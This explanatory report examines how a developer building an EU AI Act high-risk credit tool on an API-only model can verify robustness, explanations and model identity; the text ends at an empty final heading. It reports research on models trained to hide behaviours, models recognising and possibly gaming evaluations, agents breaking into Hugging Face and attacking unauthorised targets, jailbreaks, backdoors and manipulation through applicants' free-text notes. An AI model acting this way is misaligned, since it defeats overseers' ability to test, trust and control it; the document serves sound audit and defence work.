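# How developers can verify the robustness and explainability of a foundation model they reach only through an API

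## Building a high-risk product on a model reached through an API

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many different tasks. Few companies train their own. Most use an application programming interface (API) to send text to a model that runs on someone else's computers and get text back. This is black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access would let them inspect and run the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal computations.

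Using a model through an API raises few legal questions for a writing assistant but many for a high-risk system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies this term to AI systems used for purposes such as credit scoring or recruitment, and sets its strictest requirements short of a ban for them. The company that builds a high-risk system must show, among other things, that the system is robust, meaning that it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Someone must also be able to explain the system's results to the people they affect. A company that reaches its model only through an API must meet these requirements without being able to inspect the model.

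### The parties, and a credit-assessment tool

Suppose a small software company sells a bank a tool that reads loan applications. For each applicant, the tool sends a language model the applicant's file and a fixed instruction, which the company wrote and which sets out the bank's lending rules. The file contains the applicant's income, existing debts, repayment history and a few free-text notes. The model returns one word, "approve", "refer" or "decline", with a few sentences of reasons. "Refer" passes the file to a human credit officer.

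The software company is the downstream developer, because it builds on a model that another company supplies. The Act usually calls the downstream developer the "provider" of the system, which can be confusing because the company that trains or serves the model is also a provider (the model provider). The bank is the deployer, because it uses the finished tool. The applicant is the person affected, and probably doesn't know about anyone in the chain except the bank.

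The applicant turns mainly to the bank for reasons, the bank to the downstream developer, and the developer to whoever sells it the API. The seller may not be the model provider. As Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, cloud hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft offer other companies' models on their own computers, and a developer who buys there may have a contract only with the host, not with the model's maker. The US company Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5.1 directly, through two Amazon services, through Google Cloud and through Microsoft, according to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

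The host also sets its own terms. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the Amazon cloud business's page describing the model to customers, lists the permitted settings and gives 1 September 2027 as the earliest end-of-life date. A developer's findings about a credit tool built on that model therefore apply only until the model is retired, on a date the developer doesn't choose.

### What comes back from the API

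The developer sees the text of the answer, a count of the tokens used, and a few status fields. The leading model providers differ in what else they expose, but as of December 2026 they expose less than many developers probably assume.

Some mechanics first. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is:

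p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summed over all tokens j

At T = 1, the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, so the same file tends to produce the same decision. A related setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Developers who want repeatable answers have long set the temperature to 0, but this mostly no longer works on the newest models. OpenAI's migration guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software library, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, states that any temperature below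 1 produces an error on Claude 4.7 and later. Google's documentation for app developers notes that the latest Gemini models ignore the temperature setting.

An error message is better here than a silently ignored setting, but an intermediary can suppress the error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, ignores temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic's own interface would return an error. A developer could set the temperature to 0 in the credit tool's code, describe the tool as repeatable in its technical file, and get no message that the setting had no effect.

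Token probabilities can show how close a decision was, even when the text of the answer looks the same. If the model gave "approve" a probability of 0.51 and "refer" 0.48, the applicant's file was a close call; if it gave "approve" 0.99, it was not. OpenAI also withholds these probabilities whenever reasoning is on. According to its guide to reasoning models, its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, do not accept requests with reasoning off, so they return no token probabilities at all if the same rule applies to them. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for probabilities. It also ignores the seed, a number meant to make random draws repeat, and leaves empty the field that identifies the serving configuration in OpenAI's format.

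Google's support is less clear. Google Cloud's API reference lists fields for both token probabilities and a seed, but a developer moving to Google's newer Interactions API reported on the company's forum that the probability fields were missing there (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). The reference may also list a field that a particular model doesn't support, so a developer who needs token probabilities has to test whether the model returns them.

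Without them, the developer can only send the same file many times and count how often it gets each decision. That works, but it is slow and imprecise. After a hundred identical calls, the margin of error on a fifty-fifty decision is still about ten percentage points either way.

Current models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, and an auditor reviewing a credit decision would ask to see that reasoning first. None of the three companies provides the original text. OpenAI returns a summary if the developer requests one, along with the number of reasoning tokens. Google does much the same for its models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is hidden unless the developer turns it on, and Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a different model writes it.

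Anthropic also warns that asking several models to include their internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal. The credit tool requests reasons in every call. Asking for the reasons for a decision is probably different enough from asking for a transcript of the reasoning to avoid this, but the developer would do well to word the instruction carefully and count refusals.

The API connects the developer to a service, of which the model is only one part. According to Anthropic, separate safety classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests or answers) run alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and can decline a request, and the developer can configure the tool to send declined requests to another model. OpenAI says it runs classifiers on GPT-5.6 that can block an answer or pause it midway. A credit application will seldom trigger a filter built for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but if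 one does and the fallback is on, that applicant gets a decision from a different model than everyone else.

### Unchanged models, fine-tuned models and ready-made systems

How much there is to verify depends on how the developer builds. In the simplest arrangement, which the credit tool described above uses, the tool calls the model unchanged and the developer tailors only the text that the tool sends. That text may include passages looked up in the bank's policy handbook for each file (retrieval-augmented generation). Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, place this arrangement towards the low end of a scale of customisation. The scale runs from prompts through settings (such as temperature), retrieval, custom chatbots and fine-tuning to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer who stays at the low end at least knows every piece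 it added, and can vary one piece at a time to see its effect.

Fine-tuning is further training on the developer's own examples, such as ten thousand old loan files with the bank's decisions. The developer uploads the examples to a cloud host, which trains the model and often runs it afterwards. Nobody else has the resulting model, but the developer still cannot look inside it while it stays with the host. Published test results describe the original model, so they are a less reliable guide to the fine-tuned one.

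Past decisions can also reflect prejudice. Hacker and Holweg describe a hypothetical chatbot that uses a company's past data to assess eligibility for car insurance and ends up discriminating against some groups of customers. Schnurr notes that a developer who fine-tunes a model may also become the legal provider of the fine-tuned model, which would add to the duties it already has for the credit tool.

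A ready-made system, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, adds somebody else's instructions, filters and tools between the developer and the model. Schnurr gives the example of Copilot, which Microsoft has built on an OpenAI model, so even Microsoft may lack full information about what is inside the system. If the system also searches the web, its inputs change from day to day, and the search company may not know that it is contributing to credit decisions. A bank that uses a general chatbot on loan files, without going through a software company, would probably become the provider of a high-risk system itself under Article 25 of the Act.

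### Where the duty sits and where the knowledge sits

In all of these arrangements, the Act's requirements apply to the finished system, and so to the downstream developer, but the model provider has much of the relevant knowledge. That knowledge includes what was in the training data, how the model performed in internal tests, what the raw reasoning looked like in a disputed case, and when the weights or filters last changed. Schnurr lists the requirements for which a developer may need a supplier's help, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

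The model provider also lacks information, such as the bank's lending rules, who applies for loans there, and how the tool lays out a file. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers may lack the access and information to find the risks in what they have built, and that upstream developers cannot foresee every modification. They use "downstream developer" only for those who modify a model, but the point about missing information seems to apply just as much to companies that use one as it is.

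Hacker and Holweg treat every output as the joint product of the model provider and the customiser, so they propose splitting the testing between the two. The provider would test the base model in a generic setting with standard benchmarks and publish the results. The customiser would test the adapted product in its intended context, using measures that suit that context. If something goes wrong later, rerunning the case on a retained copy of the base model can show whose contribution caused it.

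The split in testing suits the credit tool, because the model provider cannot test against this bank's rules and the developer does not need to repeat a general benchmark. The rerun is harder, because a developer behind an API has no copy of the model to retain and depends on the model provider or the host to keep the old version available until the dispute arises. Hacker and Holweg describe the rerun as a safeguard for the model provider, who can point to a clean result on the base model and attribute the fault to the customiser. A developer who cannot run the same comparison would find it hard to contest that claim.

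### What it means to verify

To verify something is to check a stated property against evidence. This requires a claim that is definite enough to turn out false. "The credit tool is robust" does not qualify. "Changing the order of the documents in a file alters the decision in fewer than 1% of cases" does. (The share of cases in which a change that should not matter alters the decision is the flip rate.)

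Suppose the developer draws 300 files at random, sends each in two different orders, and finds that no decision changes. If the true flip rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no flips in 300 files would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the flip rate is below 1%. This result applies only to changes in order, to files like those in the sample, and to the model as it was on the day of the test.

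Evaluation is broader than verification. It measures how well a system performs and doesn't require a prior claim to check. A score of 87% on a financial reasoning test is an evaluation result, but it can't be used to verify the credit tool until someone has stated what score the tool needs and why the test is relevant to loan files. Monitoring tracks the tool in use, for instance by recording the share of "decline" answers each week. It can reveal changes since the tests, but the share of declines can stay steady even if the decisions were bad from the start.

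If a model provider says it has tested its model for bias, the claim may well be true, and every developer has to take some claims like this on trust. But the provider holds the evidence, so the developer can verify the claim only if the provider shares the test data, lets an independent party examine the evidence, or reports the result in a form the developer can reproduce through the API.

Before the bank switches the credit tool on, then, the developer needs answers to the following questions:

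- Which properties of the model can queries establish at all, and which would need access to its internals?
- Is the model that answers today the model that the developer tested?
- How often does the decision change when it should stay the same, whether through errors in the file, unusual applicants or deliberate manipulation?
- Do the reasons that the tool gives an applicant name what really moved the decision?
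- Which of the remaining gaps does the model provider's documentation fill, and how far can the developer check it?
- What information, access or inspection has the supplier agreed to by contract, and does that reach past the cloud host to the model provider?
- Would a regulator or a court accept the result as sufficient?

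## What testers can conclude with and without access to a model's internals

The developer of the credit tool can send the model as many files as the budget allows and record every decision. But test results are only one kind of evidence for a robustness claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also lists logs, documentation and development records, if the tester can get them.

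### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines types of access that several later papers build on. Grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box access, gives testers a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some of the activations (the numbers a model computes on its way from input to output). White-box access also includes the gradients (which show how a small change in an activation would change the output) and the freedom to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the provider built and uses the model, such as training data, code and internal test results, as well as help from staff.

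Testers can use white-box methods without holding a copy of the weights by sending their analyses to run on the provider's computers. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access.

Sources differ on what level of access fine-tuning represents. Casper and colleagues list it among the techniques that need at least de facto white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. A developer can buy fine-tuning from a cloud host and still get no token probabilities, so it is safer to list the actual permissions than to label the level of grey-box access.

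| Access | What it adds to a robustness test | What it adds to a test of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Flip rates, error rates, failures found by trial | Whether changing a fact in the file changes the decision |
| Token probabilities | Shifts too small to flip the decision | How far each fact moves the decision, even without a flip |
| Fine-tuning | How easily further training undoes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities | Little directly |
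| White-box | Attacks computed from gradients, and attacks on internal states | Whether a stated reason matches anything in the computation |
| Documents and staff | Where failures are likely, and which ones the model provider already knows | Which data or design choices may lie behind a pattern |

Suppose that reordering an applicant's documents lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.99 to 0.80. A tester who sees token probabilities can observe the drop, but one who sees only the decision from a single call will probably notice nothing, because the call still has an 80% chance of returning "approve". If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning the model has just written, so that probability may be close to 1 even if another run would have ended in a different decision.

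*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a company that deploys someone else's model as the typical grey-box investigator. That seems fair for the credit tool as a whole, since the developer has its own code, prompts and logs. But the label overstates the developer's access to the model itself, because even Charnock and colleagues' list of black-box permissions includes reading the model's raw reasoning and switching off its safety filters, and an ordinary API customer can do neither.

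### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues wrote about auditors who examine a whole model. As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box, with at most some limited documentation provided. This has changed slowly, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access is still often limited to an API, and the model provider decides who gets more access.

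They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and miss failures that lie elsewhere. As evidence, they cite failures that ordinary test sets did not catch, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger). The problem also applies to newer models, because without further assumptions, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about how a black box will behave on untested inputs. The 300-file test described earlier assumes that future files resemble the sample. Under that assumption, it gives an upper limit on how often the decision flips, but it doesn't show which applicants are affected.

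Black-box tests can give misleading results. The tester's choice of inputs biases the results, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. A model provider who knows the test can also correct the answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

Casper and colleagues then argue that black-box explanations are unreliable. They cite studies in which methods that alter inputs failed to identify what caused a decision, and others in which language models gave justifications that did not match their reasoning. Black-box testing also offers little help with repairs, because testers cannot separate the model from its filters or trace a fault to its source. The main remedy left is to train the model further on the examples it failed, which may hide the fault without removing it. As evidence that such fixes can be shallow, Casper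 and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training.

With access to a model's gradients, a tester can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage, while a black-box tester has to search for it. Researchers used the gradients of an open model to compute several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models. Testers with only API access can therefore get some of the benefit of gradients by using an open model.

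Internal states might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, testers can only collect examples of the model not pandering. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. For the credit tool, the equivalent test would look for information about an applicant's ethnicity in the model's activations. Finding none would be reassuring, but finding some would show little about whether it affects the tool's decisions, because a model can encode information without using it.

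These premises support Casper and colleagues' conclusion that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that black-box access is insufficient, but whether that is true depends on what the tester is trying to establish.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Much of the evidence in the 2024 paper comes from image classifiers and from language models that are several generations old. Results from newer experiments are more mixed.

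In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one limited to an API. Because only one team had this limit, the result is weak evidence that the limit caused the failure.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse, and one of them, which was meant to make the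 model more honest by altering its internal state, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

This is weaker evidence against white-box access than it may seem. The researchers planted the behaviours, which may make them easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and the white-box tools might do better if used more skilfully. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best-performing tools also require the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, make the model produce the user's next message, or have it continue raw text outside the chat format. An API that accepts only ordinary messages allows none of these, so the figure for the credit tool's developer is probably nearer 35.5%.

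Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access and the number of queries together. One of their tasks was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

On 1,650 small classifiers, access to internals reduced the estimation error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own analysis model was large enough. It makes sense that queries helped more, because the gap between the groups is defined by the outputs. If the credit tool approves about half of each group, testing 400 files per group gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the difference in approval rates, and testing 5,000 gives about two. The classifiers had only five inputs each, but the reasoning should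 also hold for a language model.

Access to a model's internals helped a good deal in detecting familiar kinds of lies but was much less dependable on new ones. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on replies from four large language models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Detectors trained on 3,000 examples without access to the internals averaged 0.90, while those trained on only 100 examples with one layer of activations averaged 0.92. The detectors with the most data and access scored 0.99, but this fell to 0.67 when they were tested on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

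### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access to the trained model is the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's architecture. These provide only indirect evidence, because the same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave quite differently. Querying the trained model gives concrete evidence about the system that will make the decisions. They accept that black-box access is not always enough, for example when an auditor needs to know what the model's makers intended.

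To decide how much more an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) be the credit tool's flip rate minus the 1% that the developer allows. The tool complies if g(f) ≤ 0, and the auditor can start from either presumption:

- Presume compliance, and reject it only if the evidence shows that g(f) > 0.
- Presume non-compliance, and reject it only if the evidence shows that g(f) ≤ 0.

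The choice of presumption matters a lot when there is little evidence. Suppose the developer tests ten files and sees no flips. The tool passes under the first presumption but fails under the second, because the developer can conclude only that the flip rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. A developer who has to demonstrate robustness should expect to work under the second.

Cen and Alur also claim that the findings of a black-box audit are certain to match the system's behaviour in real use. They contrast software with human recruiters, who can hide their preferences when an auditor is watching. Later in the paper they list this guarantee as future work, which is more defensible, because the guarantee fails if either the service or the model can tell a test from real use.

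### A service that treats tests differently

Goyal, Cen and colleagues simulated a dishonest service that sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen to be similar but to get the opposite decision. A detector that saw only the decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries it had, because a yes or no looks the same whichever input produced it. Raw scores and activations helped, and the activations nearest the input helped even when the detector already had the later ones.

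The credit tool's developer is in a somewhat better position, because it knows the bank's rules. If an applicant with no income and three recent defaults gets "approve", the developer can tell that something is wrong. Manipulation of decisions on borderline applications would be much harder to detect.

The developer can also make its tests difficult to single out by sending them through the live account, with the live instruction and settings, mixed in with real applications. A model provider has little reason to cheat one bank's software supplier. A more likely problem is that tests sent in bulk through a separate account run under different settings without anyone intending it. (Whether a different model is answering altogether is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

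### A model that recognises a test

A model may also distinguish tests from real use without the service's involvement. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of six models, with scores above 0.7.

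The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement on whether a model behaves as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which altering the activations linked to test awareness changed safety-related behaviour. Altering activations is the most direct way to check whether test awareness affects behaviour, but it requires white-box access.

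After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task attacks targets it has no permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may have better judgement, or it may have recognised that it was being tested, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

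*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the clear cases of that model recognising a test came mainly from the most extreme scenarios. A credit application is much more ordinary, so it probably gives a model less reason to suspect a test, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Live files might even look like tests to the model. In one part of Li and colleagues' study, six models labelled transcripts based on real coding sessions as tests in about half of their answers. This would do no harm in the credit tool if the model treated live and test files alike. The risk is that test files differ visibly from live ones, for example because invented applicants have round incomes and stock names. The developer can avoid most of these differences by taking real past files and changing one detail in each. If each version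 goes in a separate call, the model cannot detect that the developer is comparing them.

### A developer with one narrow use

The part of the argument against black-box audits that concerns the number of possible inputs is much weaker for the credit tool, because the developer only needs to know how the model behaves on loan files, with one fixed instruction and three possible decisions. The limit that a random sample places on the flip rate depends on how many files the developer tests, and hardly at all on how many could exist.

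The developer also has time and real applications, which auditors of whole models often lack. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the developer can keep testing for as long as the model is available. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, even though the model provider's own teams have the deepest technical access.

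The tool can have a good average and still treat a small group badly. If recent refugees make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 300 files will contain about three of them. The tool could give most refugees erratic decisions without much effect on the overall flip rate. The developer can draw a separate sample for each group it has reason to worry about, but it has to think of the group first. The model provider's documents and staff could help with this more than the model's weights, by identifying populations that the training data covers poorly.

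A narrow use helps less with verifying explanations. The developer can change each entry in a file and see which changes alter the decision, but cannot see whether the model's stated reasons correspond to anything in its computation.

The free-text notes are the hardest part to test. A loan applicant can write anything there, including text designed to manipulate the model, so testing a random sample of honest files reveals almost nothing about the risk. Like the auditor of a whole model, the developer faces an enormous number of possible inputs and an opponent who chooses among them. The developer can still use white-box methods indirectly, by computing attacks on an open model and trying them on the tool, as researchers did when they tested GPT-4 and Claude 2. A successful attack shows that the tool is vulnerable, but if every attack fails, the developer can conclude only that those particular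 attacks failed.

Access to the weights would let testers run stronger attacks, but it would not be enough to prove that no note can turn a "decline" into an "approve". Researchers have traced in detail how networks carry out some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe extending this to large models as an open problem. A developer who needs a firm guarantee against manipulation through the notes would do better to keep them away from the model and have a credit officer read them.

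## Checking that the model answering is the model that was tested

A test result applies only to the model that produced it. If the developer measures the credit tool's flip rate in March and a different model starts answering in April, nobody knows the rate for April's applicants. The same goes for error rates, bias tests and checks on explanations. The developer therefore has to confirm which model is answering before testing anything else, and keep checking while the bank uses the tool.

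### What can change behind an API

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update in *Silent Updates* as a change that materially affects the behaviour users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. This includes new weights, as well as a new safety classifier or routing rule in front of the old weights. Some of these changes are accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

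A much-cited example of a silent update may actually be a difference between two releases. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says the version did not change, but Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, describe the same study as a comparison of two releases. If they are right, a customer who had stayed on the March release would not have seen the drop.

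A reseller may also charge for one model and send some or all requests to a cheaper one. Or a host may compress the model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. Researchers disagree about whether compression breaks the seller's promise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats a 4-bit version as a substitute that an audit should catch, whereas *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes some compressed versions among the legitimate ways to serve a model. For the credit tool, the important questions are what the seller promised and whether the compression changes any decisions.

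Finally, hosts choose their own default temperature, penalties for repeating words, default instructions and chips. These choices don't change which model is running, but they can still affect the credit tool, since a hidden default instruction could change who gets a loan.

A test may detect one of these changes and miss the others. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that a claim about identity may concern a model family, a particular version, a deployed service or the routing of a single request, and that evidence for one kind of claim does not prove another. It adds that similar behaviour does not prove that two models have the same weights.

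### Identity as a statistical test

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the genuine model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the API. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that nothing is wrong:

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x

The alternative is that the two differ for at least one prompt. A reseller that sends a fraction ρ of requests to a substitute P′ produces a mixture:

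Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρP′

A good test rarely flags an honest seller (a low false-alarm rate) and usually flags a dishonest one (high power). A test with a power of 0.3 would miss seven dishonest sellers in ten, so passing it is only weak evidence of honesty.

This version of H₀ is too strict for real services, because an honest host that adds a repetition penalty violates it. Mei and colleagues therefore test a broader hypothesis, that Q matches the genuine model under at least one legitimate configuration. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis.

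### How API-TAIL works

API-TAIL, published in October 2026, needs only the text of the API's replies and a copy of the claimed model that the auditor can run. It assumes that a change of settings makes all the replies slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, while a substitute model adds individual replies that stand out.

1. **Score each reply.** The auditor feeds the prompt and the reply into the local copy and reads off the probability p of each token in the reply. The token's surprisal is s = −log p. At each position the model's own probabilities also give an expected surprisal H and a variance σ². The reply's score is

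   z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²), summed over the tokens of the reply

   If a reply's total surprisal is 60, and the model would expect 45 with a standard deviation of 5, then z = 3.

2. **Fit the temperature.** The scores depend on the temperature, which the auditor may not know. The auditor tries 151 values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift that the host's settings cause.

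3. **Count the atypical replies.** K is the number of replies with z above 3 at the fitted temperature.

4. **Compare K with a threshold.** The auditor generates honest replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of simulated honest audits do not exceed. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and a larger K raises the alarm.

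The thresholds were between 5 and 8 atypical replies out of 200. If a reseller diverts 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, and roughly 30% to 45% of those must look atypical to exceed the threshold. The share needed is slightly lower if some replies from the genuine model also look atypical.

### What API-TAIL detected and missed

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with replies limited to 30 or 400 tokens. On 26 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) they had classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069. To measure power, the probability of detecting a substitution, they mixed real replies from other models into replies from the claimed one. With 200 requests and 10% of replies substituted, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 0.99. An audit cost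 less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The method failed in one setting, where the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed model, served by its developer's own platform. On long replies, power was 0.00 at 10% substitution, even after the number of requests was doubled to 400, and only 0.07 at 25% substitution. When another company served the same older release, power at 10% was 0.69, so the similarity of the two models cannot be the whole explanation. The developer's platform probably used settings that made the older model's replies look typical of the newer one. This failure matters in practice because a host that is slow to upgrade, or that wants to save money discreetly, might well serve the previous release.

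The false-alarm figure also depends on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues analysed ten other endpoints separately because these used 4-bit weights, ignored the temperature setting or added their own instructions. Six of the ten served Gemma. On long replies, the test flagged five of those six more often than the 10% that the study allowed, and one of them in more than half of audits. An alarm may therefore mean that the host has an unusual setup, so the developer should ask about the setup before accusing the host of substitution.

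### Why the earlier tests lost their power

Mei and colleagues compared API-TAIL with two earlier methods. Model Equality Testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, collects replies from the API and from a reference copy and measures how much the two sets differ. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues collects one reply from the API and many from a local copy for each prompt. It then ranks the API's reply among the local ones by how unlikely its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the standard Cramér–von Mises test checks this.

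On short replies with 10% substitution and 200 requests, both earlier methods had a power of 0.00, while API-TAIL had 0.33 for Qwen and 0.89 for Gemma. The earlier methods respond to any shift in the replies as a whole, and a repetition penalty or a new temperature can shift them more than a reseller who replaces one reply in ten. A threshold high enough to pass every honest configuration is then too high to detect the reseller's substitution.

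Auditors can avoid this by comparing the API with a single reference configuration, but then they get false alarms. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Model Equality Testing on genuine models while varying the instructions, temperature and retrieved text. The test gave a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials.

The earlier tests can still be useful despite the zeros. Mei and colleagues had to adapt them for the comparison, and a developer who knows the host's exact settings can use a stricter threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that, under matched settings, their test detected a 4-bit version of a model better than a test of the Model Equality type did.

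### When the weights are not available

API-TAIL and the rank-based test both require the claimed model's weights, which developers can download for Qwen or Gemma but not for Claude or GPT-6. The few token probabilities that some APIs return are a poor substitute. When Mei and colleagues restricted the scoring to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, power on the long Qwen replies fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

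KBF needs a trusted reference endpoint instead, such as the model maker's own API. It relies on facts at the edge of what a model knows, such as the boiling point of an obscure chemical. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even when the answer is wrong, and other models tend to give different ones. The auditor asks the reference model to propose many such facts, keeps the questions that it answers consistently, and stores the answers. A second run measures how often the reference disagrees with its own stored answers. The auditor takes a 99% upper confidence limit on that rate, p₀, and then puts the questions to the suspect endpoint. If k of n usable answers disagree, the p-value is

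Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

and a value below 0.05 raises the alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, disagreed with itself on 1.3% of 224 questions, which puts p₀ at about 4.4%. One reseller's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" disagreed on 13.4%, far more than chance would explain.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 models against each other. KBF detected all 155 commercially plausible substitutions, in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. In a survey of six reselling platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, including six sold as Claude. A flag means that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause. KBF is weaker when a reseller diverts only some of the traffic. In simulations, the share of requests sent to the substitute had to reach between 15% and 55%, depending on the models,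 before KBF caught 95% of cases. A reseller that recognised the questions could also evade detection by forwarding them to the genuine model.

If the credit tool's developer buys a closed model through a cloud host or reseller, it can use KBF with the maker's API as the reference. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 at recorded prices, not counting the one-time work of preparing the questions, so the developer can afford to run audits routinely.

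A developer who buys access directly from the model's maker has neither the weights nor a more trustworthy endpoint to compare with. The developer can only record how the model behaves during testing and check later whether that behaviour has changed. This comparison will not reveal whether the maker was already serving something other than the model in its published evaluations.

### Detecting change against a stored baseline

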